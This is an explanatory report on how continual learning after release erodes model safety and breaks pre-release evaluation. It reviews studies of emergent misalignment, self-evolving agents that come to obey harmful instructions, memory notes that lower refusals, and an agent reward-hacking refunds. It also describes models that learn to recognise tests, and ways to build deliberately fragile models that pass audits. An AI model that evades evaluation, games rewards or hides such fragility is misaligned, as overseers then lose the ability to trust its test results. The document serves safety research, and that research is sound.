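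Private experience need not be random. A hospital's instance, for example, sees medical records every day. If each instance also had a steady private part of 0.05 in its own direction, it would end about 714 units from the reference checkpoint and 721 from any other instance. Instances may also influence one another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can pick up misalignment from number sequences that a misaligned model wrote. Real training also usually includes something the toy model lacks, such as a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Experiments are needed to measure how much behaviour changes per unit of distance.

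### Why some training methods forget less

Most of these experiments use one-off fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model once on a new task and test it before and after. In some, they train the model on several tasks in sequence, which is closer to continual learning, but they still choose the tasks. Very few involve learning from real users.

How far an update moves a model depends largely on where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for its own answers, as Cursor's models do. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods by teaching a Qwen model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and teaching a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them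 on unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving the old ones nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning weakened old skills as it improved the new one, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. In their digit task, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning samples labels to which the network already gives a fairly high probability and strengthens the correct ones, so it tends to settle on a nearby solution. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the network towards whichever correct labels the researchers supplied, even if the network gave them a low probability. When the team used the correct labels closest to the original network's outputs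 for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Staying close to the model's existing outputs therefore seems to protect old skills, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

This is mildly reassuring for systems like Cursor's, but Shenfeld and colleagues studied one round of training at a time, and small losses could accumulate over many rounds.

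Studies disagree about whether models forget earlier tasks when reinforcement learning trains them on several in sequence. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models forgot little when trained this way, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks caused much more forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting in models that handle both images and text, using a more varied sequence of reasoning tasks. They attribute this to the common practice of penalising KL divergence on data from the current task, although the forgetting affects earlier ones.

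That diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the claim that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) partly supports the claim. Its experiments also found smaller KL divergence and less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between the two across all models and methods was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. A developer could reasonably use KL divergence to decide which updates to examine first, but a small divergence would be a poor reason to skip testing the old skills.

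*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier studies suggested, so its bad reputation may also be undeserved. Much depends on how developers choose training settings, and choosing them only for the largest gain on the new task can cause severe forgetting. The same was true of an on-policy method in which a model learns from a version of itself. A company that updates its model every few hours could easily choose settings this way, because it is usually watching the gain on the new task.

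Developers can also mix old material into new training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version that uses the model's own outputs as the old material. On a sequence of tasks, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. A replay budget of 10% reduced the average drop to 0.65 points, and a budget of 1% reduced it to 2.29.

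Another option is to train fewer layers. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) trained an image-recognition network on sequences of tasks, varying how many of its eight blocks could change. In their most detailed analysis, which used images of clothing, training more blocks brought larger gradients and more forgetting, and the two became more closely linked. This can be consistent with the poor results for weight distance. Within one network trained in one way, bigger updates probably do more damage, while a comparison across training methods depends more on the direction of the updates. The networks were small, and the researchers did not retune the training settings for each depth. They also found that the ranking of five methods for limiting forgetting changed with the number of trainable blocks, so a method that works in one set-up may work less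 well in another.

The training method also affects how a behaviour changes inside the model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) traces the internal patterns behind two faults, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Supervised fine-tuning altered these patterns substantially, while reward training changed the behaviour but left most of the pattern in place. If that is typical, an auditor's account of where a fault is located should stay useful for longer after reward training than after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fault may have become more or less common.

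### Safety can fall while skills hold up

Old skills and safe behaviour don't necessarily decline together. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have since built on this finding by studying what happens over several updates.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained only an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They trained it on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples for each, and added finance and science in an extension. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

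| Training method | Start | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in (10%) | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the first three subjects more than halved the model's safety score, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. A developer who relied on MMLU to check each update would have seen almost nothing wrong. The order of the subjects made little difference, and the adapter's small size did not prevent the loss.

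SafeAnchor, the method Guo and colleagues propose, identifies the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safe answers. It does this with 500 examples of refused harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. If the columns of a matrix *V* are these directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, and *g* is the gradient from the new material, the basic method updates the weights with

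g − VVᵀg

which removes the part of the change that lies along the protected directions. The full method relaxes this where safety matters less, and it penalises changes to the model's answers on the safety examples. After each subject it also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and retrains briefly if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. After three subjects this kept the safety score at 85.2, at a cost of 1.3 points on the new subjects.

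That is a large improvement, though the score still fell by about two points per subject. Each subject involved far more training than a small routine update might, so a developer cannot use the figure to estimate how much a month of live learning would lower the score. The method also protects only what its safety examples represent.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied which harmless training examples most weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instructions, chosen in different ways, and then tried to provoke harmful answers. Attacks on the original Qwen model succeeded 2.1% of the time. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, they succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for randomly chosen examples and 5.8% for those with middling gradients. The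 most damaging examples tended to be questions that called for very short answers, unlike the model's usual long replies. Few people reviewing the data for safety would have flagged them. Over a sequence of four tasks, filtering examples by gradient cut the success rate of attacks on a smaller Qwen model from 16.6% to 6.0%.

Their figures also show how hard it is to set one safe limit for KL divergence. The Llama model that learned from the large-gradient examples had a divergence of 0.14 from its original version, and attacks on it succeeded 15.1% of the time. The Qwen model that learned from the middling examples diverged more, at 0.17, but attacks on it succeeded only 5.8% of the time.

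Bach and colleagues build on earlier evidence that a safe model occupies a "safety basin", a region of possible weights with sharp edges. Small updates within the basin do little harm, but one more that crosses the edge can make safety collapse. If so, a long run of harmless updates does not guarantee that the next will be harmless. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, safety fell substantially at every stage, so developers should probably prepare for both sudden collapse and repeated decline.

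*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to real continual learning. It examines "misevolution", the unintended results of systems improving through their own activity. In one system, Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. The team ran it for 200 training steps on two Qwen models and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The proportion of safe responses fell gradually in both, although the models were practising programming. This could happen without anything explicitly harmful in the self-written training data. Additional safety training raised one model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

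Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises tasks based on its recent failures. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions of the kind it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. These systems learned in simulated settings without customers, but nobody selected their training examples one by one, which would also be true of most learning after release.

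Stored memory can change a model's behaviour as much as new weights can, and more suddenly. In the paper, an agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights wrote itself notes on strategy during three rounds of programming work. Its refusals of risky programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights never changed. Instructing it to treat the notes as references and not as rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%. In another experiment, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings.

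All these losses occurred without sabotage, though an attacker could also build a model to pass its tests and fail after a single update.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes, with no comment or explanation. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% before. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The paper calls this effect emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

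Control models that learned from secure code did not show similar behaviour, and neither did models that learned from the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the examples imply matters more than the code itself. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Live training can also reward such tricks, as it did with Composer's invalid tool requests, but it isn't known whether learning tricks that mild would change a model's other behaviour.

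Ordinary refusal tests might well miss this kind of change. The models that wrote insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, even while giving malicious advice to people who had asked for help. Some versions misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. Stopping training early isn't a simple fix either. The team tested a Qwen model every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, its misalignment began to diverge from that of a model trained on secure code, while its skill at the assigned task was still improving.

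*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer who could make such predictions reliably would know where to test first. These experiments all show that narrow fine-tuning can have wide effects. But they used one-off fine-tuning on uniformly bad examples, so they do not show how often the mixed feedback of real users would produce such effects.

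OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case that reached the public, in which its models began to mention goblins and other creatures more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was roughly 78 times as frequent per response as it was elsewhere in ChatGPT. During training, a reward meant to encourage the personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

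The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, became training data and strengthened the tendency. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

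This happened in the company's own training, not through continual learning. It still took months to explain, even with complete records of the rewards and a symptom that anyone could count by searching for a word. A slight increase in flattery, spread across instances that each learned from different users, would be much harder to find.

### Changes between releases

The differences between successive generations of a model give a rough scale for judging how far updates move it, because customers already live with them. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations from each of four open-weight families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points between generations, 3.6 times what would be expected by chance if nothing had changed. Of these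 changes, 47.5% were for the worse.

These were new releases with many differences in training and sometimes in size, so the average does not predict the effect of small updates. The models had at most 12 billion weights, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the standard ones. But the individual results are a reason not to assume that models in the same family will score alike. On the truthfulness test, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% between the first two generations and then fell to 24.7% in the third. A company that approved the second generation and assumed the third would score the same would have relied on a figure more than twice the new model's actual score.

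## What tests before release can show about a model that keeps learning

A company can test a new generation of a model before moving to it, because the new model arrives on a known date and stays the same until the next one. If a model learns in use, testers can examine it thoroughly on the day of its release, but customers may be using different weights within hours.

### The tested model and the model in use

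When a government institute tests a model before release, it assumes that people will use the same model afterward. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, explains how learning after release breaks this assumption.

Barez illustrates the problem with a fictional coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators check whether it will write malicious software (it refuses), how much it can help someone exploit known security holes (a little, with warnings) and whether its own code follows standard security guidelines (it does). If CodeBot's weights stay fixed, these findings hold until the developer issues a new version. But if its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, after six months they are using a model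 that the evaluators never tested.

The findings can go out of date even if nobody attacks CodeBot. It could become better at exploiting vulnerabilities by discussing them with security researchers who have legitimate reasons to ask. If programmers object when it refuses a request, it could learn that people who object usually have a good reason. That may be true, but CodeBot would then also help the few who don't. Barez adds that it might come to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than others. Even a new round of tests would then be misleading.

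Chan makes the same point about model cards, the documents in which developers publish test results and known limitations when they release a model. She compares them to nutrition labels and notes that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST require or recommend them. Nobody can assume that a card's results still hold once the model has changed. Chan also thinks current tests are too expensive to repeat continually.

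Whether every version can be tested depends on the test. In the Fortune 500 scenario, which produces 720,000 new versions a day, running only the 200 harmful prompts that Guo and colleagues used as a check between subjects would take 144 million responses a day. Cursor's Tab already handles more than twice as many requests a day, though they are much shorter. Experts could not red-team every version.

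Chan and Barez both point out that a model that learns from its interactions may learn to pass tests if it is tested often. Engineers can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy, so that the original never receives the questions. This doesn't help if the model has already learned from users to tell a test from ordinary work.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a frozen model is not necessarily safer, because as the world changes it either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. New safety rules may also require new behaviour, which a learning system could pick up without retraining from scratch. These are good reasons not to leave a model frozen for years. But when a frozen model goes wrong, investigators can examine the exact weights that passed the original tests and find out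 what those tests missed. Developers can also respond to change by testing and releasing a new checkpoint.

### The last-mover advantage

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, then train it to be honest, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Later learning can damage earlier learning, as it did in the one-weight memory, but developers freeze the weights soon after the safety training, so no later training can weaken it. Some safety researchers call this the last-mover advantage.

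When a model keeps learning after release, its users make the last changes to it. Barez notes that the same weights hold a model's safety training and its other abilities, with nothing separating the two. Ordinary updates can therefore weaken refusals, as happened in several of the fine-tuning experiments.

Safeguards other than safety training also depend on the model not learning anything after they are applied. Some developers leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training text. A frozen model can still read such material in a conversation but doesn't retain it, whereas a model that keeps learning could absorb it over months. A malicious user could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. Developers also use monitors to check a model's inputs, outputs or written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers calibrate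 these monitors on the reference checkpoint. As an instance learns, its monitor may raise alarms about requests the instance now handles well and miss new faults.

Developers could end every round of learning with more safety training, so that safety training is again the last change to the model. This looks practical with shared updating, since a company like Cursor already tests each checkpoint before serving it. With separate updating, someone would have to do it for every instance. Chan says that the reinforcement learning developers use to align their models is too expensive to repeat. She is probably right about the full process, but a short round of safety training may be enough after a small drift, as SafeAnchor's brief retraining suggests. It may also not be enough, as was the case with Shao and colleagues' self-trained model.

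### What outputs cannot reveal about the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of questioning before release can show that a model's next update will be safe.

Their argument starts with a set *O* of forbidden pairs. Each pair is an input and an output that the model must not give in response, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a usable answer. They call a model aligned if it produces none of these pairs. Now suppose the model takes one gradient step on some data *V*, following the update rule given earlier.

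The model is robust to *V* if it still produces no forbidden pair after this step, whatever the step size. The theorem covers any non-empty *O* and *V*, apart from some degenerate cases. It shows that a model can be aligned before the step without being robust to it, and that no black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify that a model is robust.

A model with two weights illustrates why. It multiplies its input by *w₁* and then by *w₂*:

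output = *w₂* × *w₁* × input

Suppose one version has both weights equal to 1, while another has *w₁* = 100 and *w₂* = 0.01. The weights multiply to 1 in both versions, so both return their input and give the same answer to every question. Each version then takes one training step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 1.1. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1.

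| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| *w₁*, *w₂* before the step | 1, 1 | 100, 0.01 |
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *w₁*, *w₂* after the step | 1.01, 1.01 | 100.0001, 1.01 |
| Output for input 1 | about 1.02 | about 101 |

The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight. In the unequal version, the large *w₁* therefore produces a large change in *w₂*, which rises from 0.01 to 1.01. The large *w₁* then multiplies that change by 100. In general, the output after the step is

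1 + 0.01(*w₁*² + *w₂*²) + 0.0001

A tester can learn the product of the two weights from the outputs but not the sum of their squares, which the effect of the update depends on.

In this tiny model an unequal split can only push the output higher. The theorem covers layers with at least two hidden neurons, where the output can reach any chosen value. In the proof, Bakman and colleagues write the last part of a network as the product of two matrices, *W₂W₁*, and replace them with *W₂A* and *A*⁻¹*W₁*. *A* and its inverse cancel, so the network's output stays the same for every input, but its gradients change. They show that some choice of *A* will make one step on *V* produce a chosen forbidden output, and that the number of forbidden outputs an update can release this way can grow in proportion to the number of hidden neurons.

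The theorem shows that a model can pass its tests and still be one update away from failing badly, but not that such models are common. The proof also depends on choosing *A* to suit a particular set of data, and nobody knows exactly what a released model will learn from its users. A hidden fault would therefore matter in practice only if it responded to data that its maker had not seen.

### A model built to fail after one update

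Bakman and colleagues tested this by building deliberately fragile versions of two language models. They trained each version for one gradient step on 32 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, and measured how safely it responded to the harmful requests in AdvBench. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B and show the share of responses that a separate safety model classified as safe.

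| Data for the single update | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| The Alpaca examples used to build the fragile model | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| Dolly, another set of general instructions | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Other fragile versions failed in different ways after the Alpaca update. One answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6.2% afterwards, because it had begun to give dishonest answers. Another had revealed none of the private information in a test set before the update, but revealed all of it afterwards. Fragile versions of Mistral-7B behaved much the same.

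Unfamiliar examples of a similar kind triggered the hidden fault, but mathematics examples barely did. The size of the step also mattered. When the team tried to build a Llama model that would fail after a step ten times smaller, the model gave unsafe answers to nearly half the AdvBench requests before any update, so an ordinary test would have caught it.

These results suggest giving a copy of the model some trial updates before release and testing it again. This isn't a black-box test in the theorem's sense, because the tester changes the weights. Trial updates on general instructions would have exposed the fault in the fragile Llama model, but updates on mathematics would have missed it. The trial data should therefore resemble what the model will learn from after release, and a good result is much weaker evidence about updates on other kinds of data.

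Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such models arise in normal training, but they think milder versions may occur naturally, for instance in models that go wrong after many harmless updates. In their experiment, the ordinary Llama model hardly changed, but the ordinary Mistral model's AdvBench score fell from 0.852 to 0.786 after the mathematics update.

Models can respond differently to the same training even if nobody designed them to. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the data. Their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then trained each network to calculate angles between cities that were all in the Americas or all outside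 them, and tested it on angles between cities from both groups. The networks' best accuracies on this test ranged from 7% to 50%. Neither a network's loss before the angle training nor its accuracy on angles within one group predicted its test accuracy well.

This result concerned skill, not safety, in networks far smaller than a chatbot, but it suggests that the problem the theorem describes may not be limited to sabotage. Examining the networks' internal activity before fine-tuning helped somewhat in predicting which would do best. When Yang and Park ranked the networks by a simple measure of that activity, the top tenth contained seven of the 15 that later did best, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

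Barez also hopes that inspecting a model's internals will help. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after each update that these were still in place, perhaps before any change showed in its answers. He acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet. One difficulty is that current methods give inconsistent results. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features, often find fewer than half of the same features when retrained on the same data with a different random seed. If an auditor retrained an autoencoder after an update and a safety feature was missing, she would not immediately know whether the model had lost the feature or the autoencoder had failed to find it.

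The theorem matters most to people who, like many outside testers, can only send a model questions. A developer has the weights, knows how it trained them and can try out updates. An outside institute needs at least some of this access to say anything about a learning model's future behavior.

### Testing histories instead of one checkpoint

A model's outputs at release cannot establish how it will behave later, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how it changes as it learns. Testing every instance after every update would be ideal, but they consider this infeasible for general-purpose models that learn from each user. They suggest studying many possible learning histories before release and forecasting how particular instances will develop afterwards.

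Before release, evaluators would start many copies of the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, and let each learn from a long simulated history. They could write some of the inputs themselves, including attempts to corrupt the model. Simulated users could provide others and react to what the model says. If the model can choose its own tasks or look things up, the sandbox should allow that too. At intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test what each copy can do and how it tends to behave, and then switch learning back on.

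For CodeBot, evaluators might simulate 300 programming teams for six months each and run the tests after every simulated week, for a total of 7,800 rounds of testing. If none of the 300 copies became dangerous, and the simulated teams were a fair random sample of real ones, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of instances would become dangerous within six months, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With a million instances, nearly 10,000 could still become dangerous. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 simulated histories.

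The length of the histories also matters. The safety of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent collapsed shortly after round 50, so evaluators who stopped there would have approved it.

They would also have to choose tests that stay meaningful as the model learns, since the right answers may change. Chan mentions metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. A tester can check this even after the laws change, without specifying the correct response to every situation. Chan warns that researchers have not yet applied such methods to continual learning, and that the methods are unlikely to be enough alone.

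After release, a predictive monitor would estimate how an instance's behaviour will change, based on the instance's current state and likely next experiences. Its training data would come from the sandbox, where each simulated history records a state, what happened next and the later test results. The monitor should also report the uncertainty of its estimates and flag inputs that look like attempts at manipulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an existing model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context, while its weights stay fixed. For changes to the weights, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how fine-tuning gradually moves a model in dangerous directions, and uses this to score the risk of individual training examples.

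Existing output filters may not be enough on their own. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that these filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but may miss a model's new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late.

### Small differences and separate end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could defeat their own proposal. One is sensitivity to small differences. A monitor can only learn from simulated histories if similar instances with similar experiences develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system they don't, and a gap between two states that starts at size δ₀ grows on average like

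δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, is greater than 0. If the gap doubles every week, it becomes about a million times larger in 20 weeks. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends a forecast by only ten weeks. This is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain point even though meteorologists know the governing equations well.

The evidence on neural networks is mixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied networks during training, altered one copy slightly, and then trained both on identical data in the same order. Near the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies towards different solutions. Networks that had been through a long first round of training were far more stable, which is encouraging because a released model has been through such training. But for some language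 tasks, a longer first round made the models less stable. In the image networks where the team tracked the gap between copies over time, it did not grow exponentially, so the comparison with weather may be too pessimistic.

Model size may also help. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the outputs of larger language models trained with different random seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

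Safety scores can nevertheless depend on chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models several times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single unchanged model also gave varying scores, so measurement error may explain part of that gap. In every case, however, fine-tuning on human-written answers made the models substantially less safe, so a forecaster could have predicted the direction of the change but not its exact size.

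The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, or attractors. For example, an assistant that learns from its user's approval may start out slightly inclined to disagree, and its user may come to value frank advice and reward more of it. If the assistant is slightly inclined to flatter instead, the user may come to expect praise and reward that. Each habit reinforces itself, so after a few months an instance with one habit does not easily switch to the other. Evaluators whose simulated users all liked frank advice would not discover that some instances can learn to flatter.

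Both obstacles are easier to detect than to rule out. Testers can demonstrate sensitivity with two histories that start almost alike and end far apart, and they can reveal another end state with one history that settles somewhere new. But no number of uneventful histories proves that a different sequence of inputs would also be harmless, and an attacker can search for a sequence that the sandbox missed.

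Sensitivity to small differences makes it hard to forecast what will happen to a particular instance, but evaluators can still estimate how often instances go wrong, just as climatologists can estimate how often a region has storms without predicting the date of each one. The calculation for CodeBot does not assume that small differences stay small. It also allows for several end states, because a fair sample will usually include any common outcome. Its weak point is that it assumes the simulated histories resemble the real ones. It also gives no protection against attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random.

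Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the severity of these obstacles is an empirical question, and that developers may be able to design systems that avoid them. They recommend testing today's systems this way, starting with those that learn in context or keep notes, and using the results to choose better ways of learning. They concede that it may be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system that avoids both obstacles, but they do not think anyone can know this without trying.

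One of their suggestions is a contractive update rule, which brings two instances closer together whenever both learn from the same experience. If each update cuts the difference between them by 10%, only about 12% of it remains after 20 updates. Small differences then die out, and an instance's distant past hardly affects where it ends up. Unfortunately, if one instance has learned something useful that another hasn't, such as how a hospital organises its records, this difference will also fade unless later experience keeps renewing it. A developer would want contraction for tendencies such as honesty but not for knowledge, which may be difficult because both are stored in the same weights.

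Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest stopping an instance from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. Giving a model curiosity would help it explore more possible states but would make it harder to predict. Rewarding it for avoiding surprise would make it more stable, though it might get stuck in a bad habit. All these measures are voluntary, and they expect market pressure and concern for reputation to persuade only some developers to adopt them.

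### Simulating deployment with real conversations

A sandbox test is more informative when its simulated users behave like real ones, so it makes sense to use real conversations where possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for models with fixed weights. The team takes conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a certain user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is in use, the team can compare the forecast with what happened.

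The team applied this to several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation also gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of samples from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

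The forecasts were less good at estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the team compared them with the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds, but not on average. An appendix to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that an earlier analysis had put the forecasts slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin, until the team found a transcription error in the previous model's figures. The least accurate forecast was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and expects better engineering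 to reduce them.

The method could work well with shared updating, because there is only one model to test at any moment and the conversations can be only hours old, which Williams and colleagues think may improve the forecasts. A model like Cursor's Composer also reads files and runs commands, so a simulation has to reproduce the results of those actions. In a trial on its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI used another model to imitate these results, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. When a judge was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A company that updates its model every five hours would still have to run these simulations within each cycle.

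Separate updating is much harder to simulate because the next reply depends on the instance's weights as well as the conversation. To forecast how a new reference checkpoint will behave with a hospital, the developer would first have to let it learn from the hospital's history, which records how staff reacted to the old instance. This mismatch matters little when only one reply is replaced, since the forecasts held up fairly well on conversations with an earlier model. But over six months of learning, many updates would rest on feedback about answers the new model never gave. Simulated staff could react to the new model's actual answers, but then the doubts about the sandbox would apply again.

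The developer may not be allowed to see the history. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers' conversations, temporary chats, and any conversation with an attached file. A hospital or law firm might have to run the simulation on its own computers and send the developer only the results. Public data are a possible substitute, but the forecasts based on them were less accurate. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Public data also cannot show what one hospital's instance has learned from its own staff.

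Rare faults are also hard to catch, because a single instance produces few replies. A tester needs about 8,600 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 35 times in 100,000, like the calculator trick. An assistant that answers 20 messages a day takes 14 months to produce that many, and its weights keep changing in the meantime. Engineers could instead freeze a snapshot and run it on thousands of other users' conversations in an afternoon, but those conversations may not bring out a habit it learned from its own user.

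If a frozen model shows a fault in 35 of 100,000 replies, everyone faces the same small risk in the same circumstances. Once instances have learned separately, the same overall rate could mean that 99% of them never show the fault and 1% show it in 3.5% of their replies. The developer would have to break the results down by instance to know whether to retrain the reference checkpoint or repair a small number of customers' models.

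## Auditing many instances that differ

After a model's release, auditors estimate how often it fails, check that customers are getting the model they were promised, reproduce incidents and inspect the model's internals. An auditor can do most of this on one copy when all instances run the same weights, but each task becomes harder when instances are updated separately.

### Estimating how often instances fail

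Suppose an auditor gives a frozen model 30,000 independent tests, drawn from requests like those it receives in use, and it passes them all. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 10,000, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. This limit applies to every copy under the same test conditions, whether she tested one copy or a thousand.

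Suppose a million instances have learned separately. The auditor examines 300 at random and finds them all sound. By the same calculation as for CodeBot's simulated histories, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the instances are faulty, so nearly 10,000 could still be faulty. To be equally confident that fewer than 100 are faulty, she would have to examine about 30,000 instances and find them all sound. If "sound" means failing less than once in 10,000 requests, each examination takes about 30,000 tests, so examining 300 instances takes about 9 million tests and examining 30,000 takes about 900 million.

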